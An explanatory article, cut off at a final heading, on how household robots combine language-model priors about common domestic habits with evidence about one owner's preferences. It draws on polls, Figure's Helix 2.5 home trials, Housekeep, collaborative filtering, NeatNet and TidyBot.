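# How Household Robots Weigh General Common Sense Against One User's Preferences

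## The two sources of knowledge about what a user wants

A household robot is a machine that does domestic chores such as tidying, laundry or emptying the dishwasher. To do a chore well, it needs the physical skill to move objects and some idea of where and how the people in the home want those objects to end up. Its two sources for that idea are general knowledge of what most people do at home and evidence about the particular person it works for.

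Suppose a robot is putting away a clean cup from the dishwasher. It can place the cup upright or upside down, with the handle to the left or right, on any of three shelves. All twelve arrangements satisfy the instruction "put the cups away". The user may not care which one the robot picks, or may want exactly one of them.

### Shared wants, divided habits and private facts

Some of what the robot needs to know holds for almost every user. For example, a cup belongs in a cupboard or on a shelf, not on the floor, and it shouldn't be put away while there is still coffee in it. People leave these preferences out of their instructions because they take them for granted. If each new owner had to explain them, the robot would create more work than it saved.

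Polls show no consensus on whether to store cups upright or upside down. 1News' *Should cups be stored upwards or downwards?* (2021) reports a survey of New Zealanders by the research company Perceptive, in which 45% preferred upside down and 44% upright. Scripps News' *Should glassware be stored upside down?* reports a 2022 Instagram poll by the American homemaking brand Martha Stewart. Of the 10,020 readers who responded, 53% stored drinking glasses rim up and 47% rim down. Those readers chose to take part, so the exact split isn't very reliable. The two polls also differ on which habit is more common.

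People have reasons for storing cups either way up. A rim that touches the shelf may pick up germs, while an upright cup collects dust, and a wet cup drains better upside down. A robot could know all of this and still be no better at predicting which way its owner stores cups. Stephen Archer, an expert interviewed by 1News, thought that neither way is better and that people follow what they grew up with. If he is right, the habit is hard to infer from facts about cups, but it should remain stable once the robot has learned it. Chowhound's *When To Store Glasses Facing Up Vs Down* also assumes that most people have a set way of doing it. This is a food writer's remark rather than a measurement, but it seems plausible. If the habit is stable, one answer about orientation can cover every ordinary cup the robot handles afterwards.

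Divided habits can still follow a pattern. In the New Zealand survey, younger people leaned towards upside down and older people towards upright, so a robot that knew its owner's age could adjust its guess slightly, though it would still be guessing from the owner's age group.

Some facts are private, such as which cup the user means by "my favourite cup". The robot can infer from general knowledge that people have favourite cups, and perhaps that a favourite belongs within easy reach, but not which cup is this user's favourite. The same goes for a cup that the family sets aside for the grandparents. No survey of other households, however large, would reveal these facts, so the robot has to learn them from this household.

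One object can involve all of these. The grandparents' cup stays off the floor, like everyone's cups. It stands upside down because that is this family's habit, and it goes at the back of the top shelf for a reason only the family could explain.

Whether people share a preference or differ on it also depends on the population. In *TidyBot*, a study of a robot that tidies rooms, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) stress that the right place for an object depends on cultural norms as well as individual taste. Their example is shirts, which one person wants in a drawer, another on shelves and a third hanging in a closet. A habit that nearly everyone shares in one country may well vary between households in another, and a robot that treats that habit as common sense will be wrong in the second country with no sign of its mistake.

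### General prior, personal model and default

A *language model* is a system trained on large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, to predict and produce text. People have written a lot about kitchens, so a language model is an easy way to get general knowledge about them. Researchers have measured how accurate that knowledge is.

A *general prior* is a prediction of what a person wants, based on what most people want and made before there is any evidence about that person. For the cup, a sensible general prior would make "on a shelf or in a cupboard" almost certain. If the Martha Stewart poll were the only information about orientation, the prior would put 53% on upright and 47% on upside down. The prior is much less certain about orientation because the *between-person spread* is larger. This spread is how much people differ from one another on a matter, as distinct from what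 the average person wants.

A *personal model* is a prediction of what one user wants, learned from that user's examples, answers or corrections. If the robot puts three cups away upright and the owner turns each one over, the model should predict that the owner wants the fourth upside down. The model is empty when the robot arrives, and it will contain little about most matters for a long time, since few people will demonstrate the right place for every object they own.

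A *default* is what the robot does when it has no evidence about this user. It is an action, whereas the general prior is a prediction. The default usually follows the prior, so a robot with the 53% estimate stands the cup upright. A designer could instead have the robot ask, or leave the cup on the counter, which nobody prefers but which does little harm. Even an accurate prior can lead to a bad default, since the 53% estimate is correct for that poll but is a poor reason to rearrange somebody's cupboard.

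### Two opposite errors

A robot that relies too heavily on the general prior imposes the majority's habit on people who differ. If a hundred households split as the poll did, and each had a robot that always stood cups upright, fifty-three would get what they want and forty-seven would find every cup the wrong way up. Each mistake is trivial, but the same households face it with every load of dishes and must either turn the cups over themselves or live with it.

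The error grows when a task involves several choices. Suppose that 60% of users want the handle to the right and 70% want cups on the lowest shelf (both figures are invented), and that these habits are independent of each other and of orientation. A robot that goes with the majority each time then gets the whole arrangement right for

0.53 × 0.60 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22

of its users, or fewer than one in four, even though it made the best available guess at every step. This overstates the trouble somewhat, since plenty of people have no opinion about handles. It does show why "what most people want" for each detail can add up to something that most people don't want.

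Asking too much is the opposite error, because answering questions takes effort that the robot was meant to save. If the robot handles a dozen cups a day and asks about the orientation of each one, its owner answers 4,380 questions in a year, though the first answer would probably have been enough. Other questions aren't worth asking even once. A hundred owners would all give the same answer to "should this go on the floor?", so the robot would learn nothing by asking them.

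Research on household robots has drawn on both sources. Wu and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a person specifies a location for every object, which they call "tedious and impractical" for an autonomous robot. They also describe systems that learn generic rules about where objects go by averaging over many users. Averaging works well when users want the same thing, but when their habits differ it can only return the more common answer, and it gives no guidance on the grandparents' cup.

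For a robot with a fixed amount of knowledge, the two errors trade off, so asking less means imposing more. The right balance depends on how much a question would annoy the user and how much a mistake would. Better knowledge reduces both errors. A robot that can tell that people disagree about cup orientation, but not about the floor, can ask only about orientation. If there are already cups in the cupboard, it may not need to ask at all, because the way they stand is evidence of what this household prefers.

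### Robots in homes they have never seen

For a long time robot developers could avoid much of this by training a robot in the place where it would work. Figure, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, demonstrated something close to the cup example with an earlier system, Helix 02. Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* describes the robot moving clean dishes from a dishwasher to upper cabinets and drawers, in a four-minute run that Figure says involved no human help. But Helix 02 depended on data from the place where the robot would later operate, as Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) explains. Data from a kitchen can reflect its conventions as well as its layout, so the robot has less need to work out where the cups go.

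That help disappears when the robot enters a stranger's home. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, wrote in its announcement *π0.5* (2025), "Every home is different, with different objects in different places." On 17 September 2026, Figure published results from tests of Helix 2.5, the neural network that now controls its robot, in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the company had collected no training data. Figure had rented the homes for the tests, according to a post by its chief executive, Adcock (2026).

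The robot had three chores. The counts below come from 박정환's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's own write-up. The criteria come from that summary and Infobae.

| Chore | What counted as finished | Attempts finished |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) |
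| Folding towels | Four towels folded, corners within about an inch of each other, and put in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Making the bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners in the top third of the bed, and the duvet smooth, with a limit of one minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All chores | | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure gave no credit for partial results and counted a run as a failure whenever a person had to step in for safety. Even a robot that handled each toy correctly 94% of the time would clear all fourteen in only about 42% of runs, if each toy were an independent attempt.

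The robot did have general knowledge, but it was physical. Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its own collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the company collects these videos through a phone app and wearable cameras, and that more than 86,000 people contribute each week. Figure then trained the system on each chore, in places other than the 30 homes. A version trained on the same chore data but without Index finished 35 of 420 attempts, or 8%. So pooled knowledge of how people move and handle things seems to carry over to new homes rather well. These figures are the company's own, and Gulf News notes that they have not yet been independently peer reviewed.

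The trial measured whether the robot finished chores, not whether residents liked the result. In homes that Figure had rented for testing, there may have been no residents with settled habits to consult. Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance, which settled every question of preference: toys go in a basket, towels are folded so that the corners meet, and pillows go at the head of the bed. A family that rolls its towels or keeps toys on a shelf would be unhappy with runs that Figure scored as successes. That suited the trial's purpose, which was to test whether learned movements transfer to new places. But none of its chores required the robot to decide where something belongs, as putting away the cup from the dishwasher does.

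Paying customers will soon raise that question, though slowly at first. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robotics company 1X is taking orders for its $20,000 home robot, NEO, with US deliveries due to start in 2026. NEO will come with basic autonomy, and owners can book a human expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* expect wider adoption to take years. At a completion rate of 56%, owners would mostly complain about chores the robot failed to finish. As that rate climbs, a larger share of complaints should concern chores it finished in a way the owner didn't want, such as putting cups on the shelf the wrong way up.

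## What a language model knows about household habits

### From a sentence to a probability

To get a general prior from a language model, a designer first has to put the robot's situation into words. For the cup, that means naming the cup, the room and the places it could go. *Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022), a test of tidying in simulated homes, used a fill-in-the-blank sentence. For the cup, it would read "in the kitchen, usually you put the cup [in/on] ____".

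The model then scores each way of finishing the sentence. It gives every possible next word a probability based on the words so far, and the probability of a phrase is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose it gives "in the cupboard" 0.20, "in the cabinet" 0.15, "on the counter" 0.25 and "on the floor" 0.001. The remaining probability goes to phrases the robot can't use.

In the last step, the designer combines phrases that name the same place. "Cupboard" and "cabinet" mean the same thing in this kitchen, so the designer adds their probabilities to get 0.35. Dividing each place's total by the sum for all three places, 0.601, gives the cupboard 58%, the counter 42% and the floor 0.2%. Without the addition, the counter would have come first. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) describes this as a known problem with scoring by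 probability. Different wordings of one answer split its probability, so the top-scoring phrase isn't always the right answer.

Long phrases also score badly just for being long, since every extra word multiplies in another number below one. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than a hundred languages, corrects for this when scoring models that can only continue text. It divides the logarithm of each phrase's probability by the phrase's length. The result is a score, *s*, which no longer behaves like a probability. One common way to convert such scores back is

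pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

where T is a positive number that the designer picks. Take two places with scores of −0.10 and −0.12. With T = 0.1 they get 55% and 45%, and with T = 0.01 they get 88% and 12%. The model settles which place comes first, but the prior's apparent confidence depends partly on a setting that has nothing to do with cups.

A place also needs a room, because a plate belongs on a kitchen counter and not on a bathroom counter. Kant and colleagues split the prediction in two:

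P(place, room | object) = P(room | object) × P(place | object, room)

If the model gives the kitchen 0.9 and, within the kitchen, gives the cupboard 0.58, then the kitchen cupboard gets about 0.52.

### Who decides what the right place is

To check such predictions, Kant and colleagues recruited 372 annotators and built a dataset of where people think things go, covering 1,799 objects, 585 placements and 105 rooms. Each annotator saw an object and a room, and sorted the room's shelves, counters and other surfaces into three groups: where the object might be before tidying, where it would be afterwards, and where it was unlikely to be found. Ten people judged each pairing of an object category with a room type. A place counted as correct if at least six of them put it in the "afterwards" group.

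Kant and colleagues found modest agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 90% of the data fell in the range that statisticians label "fair to moderate", even though the researchers kept only the eight annotations out of ten that agreed best. People agreed most about tools, stationery and sports equipment, and least about things like fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different households keep in different places.

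The six-out-of-ten rule gives no credit for following minority habits, so a robot that puts a cup where four people in ten would keep it scores no better than one that puts it where nobody would. The rule does allow several correct places for one object, since annotators could approve as many as they liked, so a household isn't in the minority merely because it has a favourite shelf. Kant and colleagues also computed a softer score, the share of annotators who approved of each placement. A simulated robot with perfect knowledge of the annotators' answers scored 100% on the strict measure but only about 65% on the soft one, which means that even a flawless general prior would have gone against roughly a third of the individual judgements.

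That third is a rough measure of how much people differ. Some of the disagreement may come from careless clicking. The instructions also asked where an object is likely to be in a clean house, so people may have guessed about other households as well as reporting their own habits. The simulator sets each object down automatically, so the figure doesn't include differences over which way up a cup should stand.

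### How well the rankings matched

The main experiments used RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Kant and colleagues first tried it with the fill-in-the-blank sentence alone. They then added a small network that took the model's numerical representations of the words as input. They trained this network on people's placements of some kinds of object and tested it on other kinds, including cups and mugs.

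The table gives mean average precision on the test objects. A score of 1 means that every correct place ranks above every incorrect one. GloVe is an older list of word representations that can't produce text. T5 is another language model, nearly twice the size of this version of RoBERTa.

| Method | Ranking places within a room | Ranking rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, fill-in sentence only | 0.42 | 0.52 |
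| GloVe, trained on people's placements | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| RoBERTa, trained on people's placements | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| T5, trained on people's placements | 0.84 | 0.68 |

With no household training, RoBERTa did no better than shuffling the list. Most of the improvement came from the human placements, since even GloVe reached 0.76 with them. The language model extended answers about familiar objects, such as plates, to unfamiliar ones, such as cups. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Kant and colleagues' conclusion that language models capture common sense about homes.

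A robot with good rankings could still tidy poorly. Even with a complete map of the house, the simulated robot using RoBERTa's trained rankings put only 32% of the unfamiliar objects in a correct place. It also had to decide which objects were out of place, and it sometimes left misplaced objects alone or moved ones that were already in place.

RoBERTa's failure without training is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger. Miura tested two of these, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, by having them invent furnished rooms and comparing the results with scans of real ones. The frequency of each kind of furniture in a given room type correlated with its real frequency at 0.75 for Qwen and 0.67 for Gemma. The correlation vanished when Miura compared the invented rooms with real rooms of a different type, so the models weren't just listing common furniture.

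The models did much worse at predicting where furniture stands. Real objects sit close to the walls more often in bathrooms than in living rooms, and neither model reproduced such differences between room types. Miura also measured how much searching the invented layouts would save a robot looking for an object. The invented layouts saved 10% to 32% as much as a simple map built from real layouts, and still less than 60% as much after Miura smoothed both maps. Miura's objects were furniture, but a natural guess is that a model may reliably predict which cupboard holds the cups but not how they are arranged inside it.

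The models did better when the prompt included specific details. When Miura's prompt gave the position of a desk and then moved the desk to another wall, the model moved the chair it had placed most of the way with the desk. Similarly, a robot may get a better guess from a model by describing the cups already in the cupboard than by asking about cups in general.

### Looking closer before judging

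Kwon, Hu and colleagues argue in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* that a robot should rely on normal behaviour when it has no personal feedback, because asking people takes time and effort, and doing what most people would consider appropriate is a reasonable place to start. A good starting point also leaves the user with less to specify when giving feedback later.

Appropriate behaviour depends on details the robot may not have noticed. In their example, a robot is tidying a desk on which someone has built an elaborate Lego sports car. Most people would leave it alone, but they might well put away a car that a toddler had made from large toy bricks. If the robot's description of the desk contains only "a sports car", the language model can't tell these cases apart. If a bag hides the car in the robot's photograph, a better description of the photograph won't help.

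Kwon and colleagues therefore had the robot gather more views before it decided. Given a list of the objects on the surface, a language model, GPT-4, writes a question about each one, such as whether the car is made of Lego, and chooses the camera angle most likely to answer it. The robot takes the close-up, and a second model that accepts images answers the question. After up to five rounds, GPT-4 picks one of five ways to tidy the object.

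The test of the method used photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, and a majority of five annotators decided the right answer for each object. For a cup, the options are to leave it if it's clean and empty, put it on a coaster if it has a drink in it, wash it if it has dried residue, straighten the pens if somebody keeps pens in it, and throw it away if it's cracked. Each option is common sense for a cup in that condition, so the robot has to find out which condition applies.

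The method beat a version with no questions and no close-ups by an average of 27.7%, a statistically significant gain. It also beat a version that asked questions but had only the original photograph by 6%, and a version that asked plainer factual questions, for example about the cup's colour, by 5%, but neither of these gains was significant. The paper's headline improvement of 12.9% matches the average of the three figures, so it makes the benefit of extra views look more certain than it is.

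The evidence for the close-ups is stronger one step earlier, when the robot's questions are answered. People judged that the chosen close-ups could answer about 67% of the questions, against 32% for the original photographs. The image model's accuracy in answering them also rose somewhat, from 52% to 56% in one version and from 48% to 53% in another. In a trial with a real robot arm, close-ups improved the final choices by 18%, but the trial used only eleven objects, which Kwon and colleagues picked because the right action was clear.

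A robot can seem to misjudge its owner's preferences when it has actually misperceived an object. For example, it might tip the pens out of a cup and put the cup in the dishwasher because it saw the cup only from the side. The owner may well conclude that the robot doesn't understand how they like their desk, but the robot needed a view of the cup from above rather than another year of data about the owner's preferences.

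### Answers that shift with the wording

The phrasing of a question can change a language model's prediction more than it changes a person's preference about cups. Miura gave models written descriptions of real kitchens, then sorted the list of objects alphabetically without moving anything. Qwen gave a higher probability to the sorted version in about 81% of kitchens, and sorting changed its scores more, on average, than pulling the fittings away from the walls did. For Gemma, sorting had a smaller effect than moving the fittings, and in bathrooms neither model consistently gave a higher probability to the sorted list. Still, a small difference in score may reflect how a description is written rather than a fact about households.

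Instructions also affect where the models place furniture. When Miura had them list objects while "walking" along the walls, they placed furniture against the walls in every type of room, including living rooms, where real furniture tends to stand farther out.

Abbo, Lenaerts and Belpaeme (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning*, likewise warn that a language model's decisions can be inconsistent without careful prompting. They had GPT-4o decide when a robot vacuum cleaner should start work, but they didn't measure how often its decisions varied.

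*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) offers contrary evidence from prompts that asked models to choose between protecting a living creature and protecting an object, such as a spaniel and a watercolour left out in the rain. Rewording 262 of these prompts left the models' choices largely stable, although, according to the paper, other rewordings might still have an effect.

The difference may depend on how close the decision was to begin with. Suppose a change of wording cuts the odds of an answer to a third of their original value. A prediction of 99.8% that the cup doesn't belong on the floor drops to 99.4%, and the robot behaves as before. But if the robot starts with a prediction of 53% that the cup should stand upright, the same change lowers it to 27%, and the robot turns every cup over. If this is right, unstable answers do the most harm on questions where people disagree.

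A model is sometimes right to answer differently when the wording changes. *FramingQA* (2026) includes an instruction to put a candle, its holder and a plant container on the living-room table, in one version "for decoration" and in another "for clearing the table". The second version contradicts itself, and a robot ought to notice. When a change in wording doesn't affect the meaning, a designer can ask the question in several wordings and average the answers. Miura does something similar by averaging each room's score with that of its mirror image.

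### Whose habits the model has learned

Averaging can't remove a bias that every wording shares. The training text is a likely source of such bias, because far more has been written about homes in some countries and languages than in others.

*Global PIQA* is the broadest test of this. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries contributed questions about everyday life, covering 141 language varieties. Gemma 4 31B, the best downloadable model tested, averaged 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on Sub-Saharan African ones. The gap mostly shows that the model performs worse in some languages, rather than how much it knows about each culture, because these scores come from the part of the test that uses the same questions in every language and deliberately avoids local customs.

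The other part of *Global PIQA* has questions that native speakers wrote about their own surroundings, many of them involving local food or traditions. In Lingala, the best model scores 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, the scores are 95% and 76%. These gaps are better evidence of missing cultural knowledge, though each language has only 100 local questions and some sets are harder than others. The best model scores below 90% on local questions in only 12 of 136 language varieties, so in most of them current systems can answer most questions about local common knowledge.

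But these questions each have one clearly right answer and one clearly wrong one. A household robot also needs to know how customs vary. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examines models' knowledge of this variation and states its finding in the title. A robot with such a model would treat kitchens in different countries as more alike than they are. Telling it which country it's in may help less than expected, since earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that naming a country in the prompt doesn't guarantee accurate answers.

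*The Culture Within* (2026) suggests that a model may get a custom wrong either because it never learned it or because something else in its processing overrode what it had learned. The model's answers alone don't show which. The difference matters to a designer because a better prompt might help, but only if the model has already learned the custom.

### Less variety than people show

Language models also tend to repeat themselves. When Miura had Gemma generate 200 rooms of one type, it used only 7 to 18 combinations of width and depth, depending on the type. The most common combination accounted for 48% to 68% of the rooms. Qwen used 49 to 58 combinations, while almost every real room had unique dimensions. Miura sampled from the models' full range of answers, so the repetition isn't explained by a setting that limits them to their most likely answers.

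*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar outside the home. When simply asked to pick an option, people varied more in their choices than the models did, probably because people were following their own preferences.

Asking a model a hundred times which way up a cup goes is not a reliable way to estimate how much people differ, because all the answers come from one model. Suppose 95 of the answers are "upright". The robot will conclude that nearly everyone stores cups that way, although the Martha Stewart poll put the figure at 53%. Asking the model to estimate what percentage of households store cups upside down could work better, but a model that underestimates variation between countries may well underestimate it between neighbours.

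### Wrong about people, or wrong about this person

Suppose the robot stands the cups upright and the owner turns them all over. Either the model was wrong about what most people do, or it was right about them and this owner is different. From inside one kitchen these look identical. Together with the errors of perception, that makes three problems with different remedies:

| What went wrong | Example | What would help |
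|---|---|---|
| The robot misjudged the situation | It washed a cup that held pens | A closer look |
| The model was wrong about most people | It predicted that 90% of households store cups upright, when 53% do | Better data about households |
| The model was right about most people | It predicted 53%, and this owner is one of the other 47% | Evidence from this owner |

Only records from many homes can separate the last two. If the model predicts that 53% of households store their cups upright, and about 530 out of 1,000 do, its prediction was accurate. If only 300 do, the model was wrong about people in general, and the designer should correct the prior for everyone.

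Models sometimes identify a custom correctly but misjudge how much it matters. *Whose Norms?* (2026), which separates a culture's norms from an individual's wishes, found that models treated public courtesy as mandatory where people would let someone choose what was comfortable. The models also made too little allowance for people who just wanted something simple. Similarly, a household robot might correctly predict that matching cups usually go together, but keep sorting them for an owner who only wants the dishwasher emptied.

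Better knowledge of customs can only help so much, because custom is only part of why things go where they do. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes people's arrangements in terms of four considerations: putting things where others would expect to find them, fitting them to the space, grouping things that belong together, and keeping frequently used items within reach. The last depends on what each person uses, so two neighbours with identical ideas about kitchens might keep their cups in different places because one of them drinks tea all day.

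Abbo and colleagues built a vacuum cleaner that uses GPT-4o to decide when to clean. It held off while someone watched television but started cleaning when the person was on their phone, on the grounds that using a phone doesn't require silence. Such an error can look reasonable because the assumption is probably true of most people, but the cleaning would still annoy someone who was trying to read. Abbo and colleagues suggest adding the user's own habits and preferences to the prompt.

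Kwon and colleagues tested this on a small scale. They noticed that even a person who could see every photograph often disagreed with the majority answer, and that qualities such as dirtiness are partly a matter of opinion. The annotators agreed only 67% of the time. Kwon's team then took eight questions on which that person and the robot's method had made the same wrong choice, and added information about preferences. Accuracy improved by an average of 86%. Eight questions is a very small sample, and accuracy could hardly have gone down, because both had failed on all of them. But more close-ups probably wouldn't have fixed these mistakes, since someone with all the photographs had made them too.

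## Learning one person's preferences from a few examples

Kwon and colleagues already knew the person's preferences when they added them to the prompt. A household robot has to infer them from limited evidence, such as the cups already on the shelf or a few placements the owner has described. If the owner has shown it where four of the kitchen's two hundred items go, it needs another source of information about the remaining 196. Researchers have tried using other people's answers, a language model's general knowledge, and ratings of the robot's own attempts.

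### Borrowing from people with similar habits

Online shops recommend products that customers with similar tastes have bought, a technique called *collaborative filtering*. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues, 2015) applies it to tidying. The system predicts whether a user would keep two objects together, on a scale from 0 (apart) to 1 (together). It doesn't predict a shelf directly because homes differ in the number and kind of shelves.

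Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each own a cup, a glass and a tin of tea. Ana and Ben have told the robot about every pair, and Cleo has told it about two.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup and tea | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Glass and tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cup and glass | 1 | 0 | ? |

Cleo's answers don't settle where the glass goes, because she might keep all three objects apart. The average of Ana's and Ben's answers is 0.5, which doesn't help either. But Cleo has answered exactly as Ana did, and the system can use that. Its formula is

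predicted rating = μ + b(pair) + b(user) + s(pair) · t(user)

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The term b(pair) is how much more readily people put this pair together than other pairs, and b(user) is how much more readily this user puts things together than other users do. The last term represents taste, where s and t are short lists of numbers and the dot means multiplying them position by position and adding the results. The system adjusts all these numbers until the formula's results are close to the known ratings.

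One taste number each is enough for this example. Ana's and Ben's ratings average 1/3. Adding b(pair) gives the average for each pair: 0.5 for cup and tea, 0 for glass and tea, and 0.5 for cup and glass. Ana and Ben each put one pair together, so b(user) is 0 for both. If the three pairs have taste numbers of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and Ana has 1 and Ben −1, the formula reproduces all six ratings. Cleo's two answers fit a taste number of 1, so her missing rating is

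0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

and the robot puts the glass next to the cup.

Without Cleo's second answer, the robot would have only her statement that she keeps the cup away from the tea. She might simply keep most things apart, which would give her a negative b(user). Abdo and colleagues' fitting procedure favours small values for every term, so it would attribute her answer partly to that habit and partly to her taste. The prediction for the cup and glass would then fall below 0.5, and the robot would separate them.

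The robot can often collect ratings without asking anyone, by looking at how objects are already shelved. It rates a pair 1 if the two objects share a shelf and 0 if they don't, so a cupboard with fifteen objects supplies 105 ratings. After predicting the missing ratings, the robot divides the objects among the available shelves so that it separates as few well-matched pairs as possible. It can't always satisfy every rating, since someone may want pasta on the same shelf as rice and tomato sauce, but not want the rice and sauce together.

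To test the method, Abdo and colleagues surveyed 1,284 people about pairs of groceries. The answers were 48% "no", 29% "maybe" and 23% "yes". After twelve answers from a new user, collaborative filtering predicted the user's other answers correctly 65% of the time, compared with 50% for predicting the average answer for each pair. Both methods confused "yes" with "no" in only about 2.5% of cases. The averaging method's errors were mostly predictions of "maybe" for people who had a firm view. It identified only 19% of the "yes" answers, compared with 49% for collaborative filtering.

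Fifteen other people then arranged 17 groceries on up to six shelves. When the researchers removed one item, the system put it on the wrong shelf 19% of the time, compared with 36% for predictions based on the average user. With ten items removed, the error rates rose to 41% for the system and 54% for the average-user predictions. With twelve removed, the system had only five groceries to learn from and did worse than the average-user predictions, even though it also drew on more than a thousand other people's answers.

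Part of the difficulty is in the task itself, since people make mistakes at it too. Abdo and colleagues gave fifteen people the same task of placing the remaining items on strangers' shelves. They misplaced 7% of the items when there were two to place, and 24% to 34% when there were four to twelve. In 25 runs on a real robot, with fifteen objects already on the shelves to learn from and two to put away, the system chose the correct shelf for 82% of the objects.

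Collaborative filtering can't predict a user's preferences for an object that nobody has rated. For these objects, Abdo and colleagues used product categories from online shops. If nobody has rated salt, the system starts from salt's similarity to pepper, because shops list the two near each other. It then adjusts the prediction according to how far this user's other ratings depart from the shops' categories. The method couldn't make predictions for bread or sweets, because the categories didn't connect them to any rated object.

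*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) introduced a successor called NeatNet. This neural network condenses the scenes a user has arranged into a short list of numbers, which is similar for people with similar habits. From this list, it predicts coordinates for each object, so it can lay a table as well as sort groceries. Kapelyukh and Johns trained it on arrangements by 67 people and had eight others score the results out of ten. NeatNet scored 9.1 for a dining table and 8.9 for a desk, while arrangements based on patterns common to the training users, with no personalisation, scored 7.0 and 7.8. The size of that advantage is uncertain because there were only eight judges. The experiments covered where objects stood but not which way up, although Kapelyukh and Johns note that the network could also predict orientation, which the cup would need.

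An owner can't easily inspect or correct a list of numbers, and Kapelyukh and Johns acknowledge that it may not have a clear meaning. Meng and Carreno-Medrano propose basing personal models on considerations that people would recognise, such as ease of reach. Another problem is that both collaborative filtering and NeatNet need arrangements from many other people before the robot meets its first owner. Wu and colleagues designed TidyBot to avoid collecting them.

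### Turning examples into a rule

TidyBot relies on a language model to extend the owner's examples. The owner types in a few placements, and the program writes them out as lines of code, because language models have seen a lot of code and their output is then easy to process. Below these lines it adds the beginning of a comment, "Summary", for the model to complete. In a second request, the program gives the model the summary and a list of new objects, and the model fills in where each one goes. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with clothes:

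| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Examples from the owner | Yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer; dark purple shirt and black shirt in the closet |
| Rule from the language model | Light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet |
| Placements of new objects | White shirt and beige shirt in the drawer; black socks and navy socks in the closet |

The second request contains the rule but not the owner's examples, so anything the rule omits is lost. But the owner's personal model is in plain English, so someone who disagrees with it can see what's wrong.

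Wu and colleagues tested the method on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two example objects for each place. Using a version of GPT-3, it put 91.2% of new objects in the right place. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when a person wrote the summaries, and fell to 78.5% when the model was given the examples but didn't summarize them first. With no examples, it was 45.6%, while guessing would get 50% in a scenario with two places and 20% in one with five.

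The preferences in this test must have been easy to put into a sentence, since one sentence was enough to place nearly every object correctly. The researchers had written the scenarios around simple principles, such as separating winter clothes from summer clothes, and a real household may not follow any. In a separate survey, 40 participants compared TidyBot's placements with those of the strongest alternative. They preferred TidyBot's 47% of the time and the alternative's 19%, and otherwise had no preference. But they judged how well the placements matched the examples in the scenarios, not how they would arrange their own things.

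When a summary failed, it was most often because the model listed the owner's examples instead of generalising from them. Such a list is accurate but useless for new objects. The model also sometimes merged places that the owner kept separate, turning "top drawer" and "bottom drawer" into "drawers". In the cup's case, a rule that cups go "on the shelves" would lose the owner's choice of shelf.

Wu and colleagues also ran the system on a wheeled robot with an arm. In eight room set-ups, with ten objects each and three runs per set-up, it put away 85.0% of the objects correctly. The overhead camera found 92.5% of the objects, the robot identified the category of 95.5% of those correctly, and it carried out the movement successfully for 96.2%. These rates multiply to 85%. None of the failures came from misunderstanding preferences, since the language model picked the right place for the category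 it received for every object the camera found.

The rule also helped the robot's vision. To follow it, the robot only had to tell light clothes from dark ones, without naming each garment. Its image classifier was right 95.5% of the time when choosing among the rule's categories, but only 70.7% when choosing among the names of objects in the room.

These results date from 2023, and both language models and robots have improved since. The researchers also gave TidyBot the locations of the drawers and boxes in advance.

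### What the examples leave open

Although the owner supplied every example in the clothing case, the rule isn't purely personal. The only socks in the examples were white, so they fit at least two rules:

| New object | All clothes by colour | Socks in the drawer, shirts by colour |
|---|---|---|
| White shirt | Drawer | Drawer |
| Beige shirt | Drawer | Drawer |
| Black socks | Closet | Drawer |
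| Navy socks | Closet | Drawer |

Both rules fit everything the owner said, so we can't tell from the examples which one is right. The language model sorted by colour because of what it had learned about how people in general organise clothes and describe what they do. This result wasn't stable. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the same four examples but skipped the summary, it put the black and navy socks in the drawer.

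A few examples can fit more than one rule. Suppose an owner stores a wine glass and a water glass upside down, and a coffee mug and a soup mug upright. The owner may be sorting by material, with glass upside down and pottery upright, or by use, with vessels for cold drinks upside down and those for hot food and drink upright. Both rules give the same result for almost everything in the cupboard, but a glass teacup would go upside down by material and upright by use. The robot could learn which rule is right from seeing where the owner puts the teacup, but not from seeing another wine glass.

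More examples help only if they rule out some of the rules that fit the earlier ones. Owners don't know which rules remain, so they have no particular reason to choose such examples. They will probably describe typical objects, which tend to fit several rules at once. Common sense is a reasonable way to choose among the remaining rules, but a robot that presents the result as "your preference" attributes to the owner a choice that came from the language model.

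### Retraining a planner on ratings

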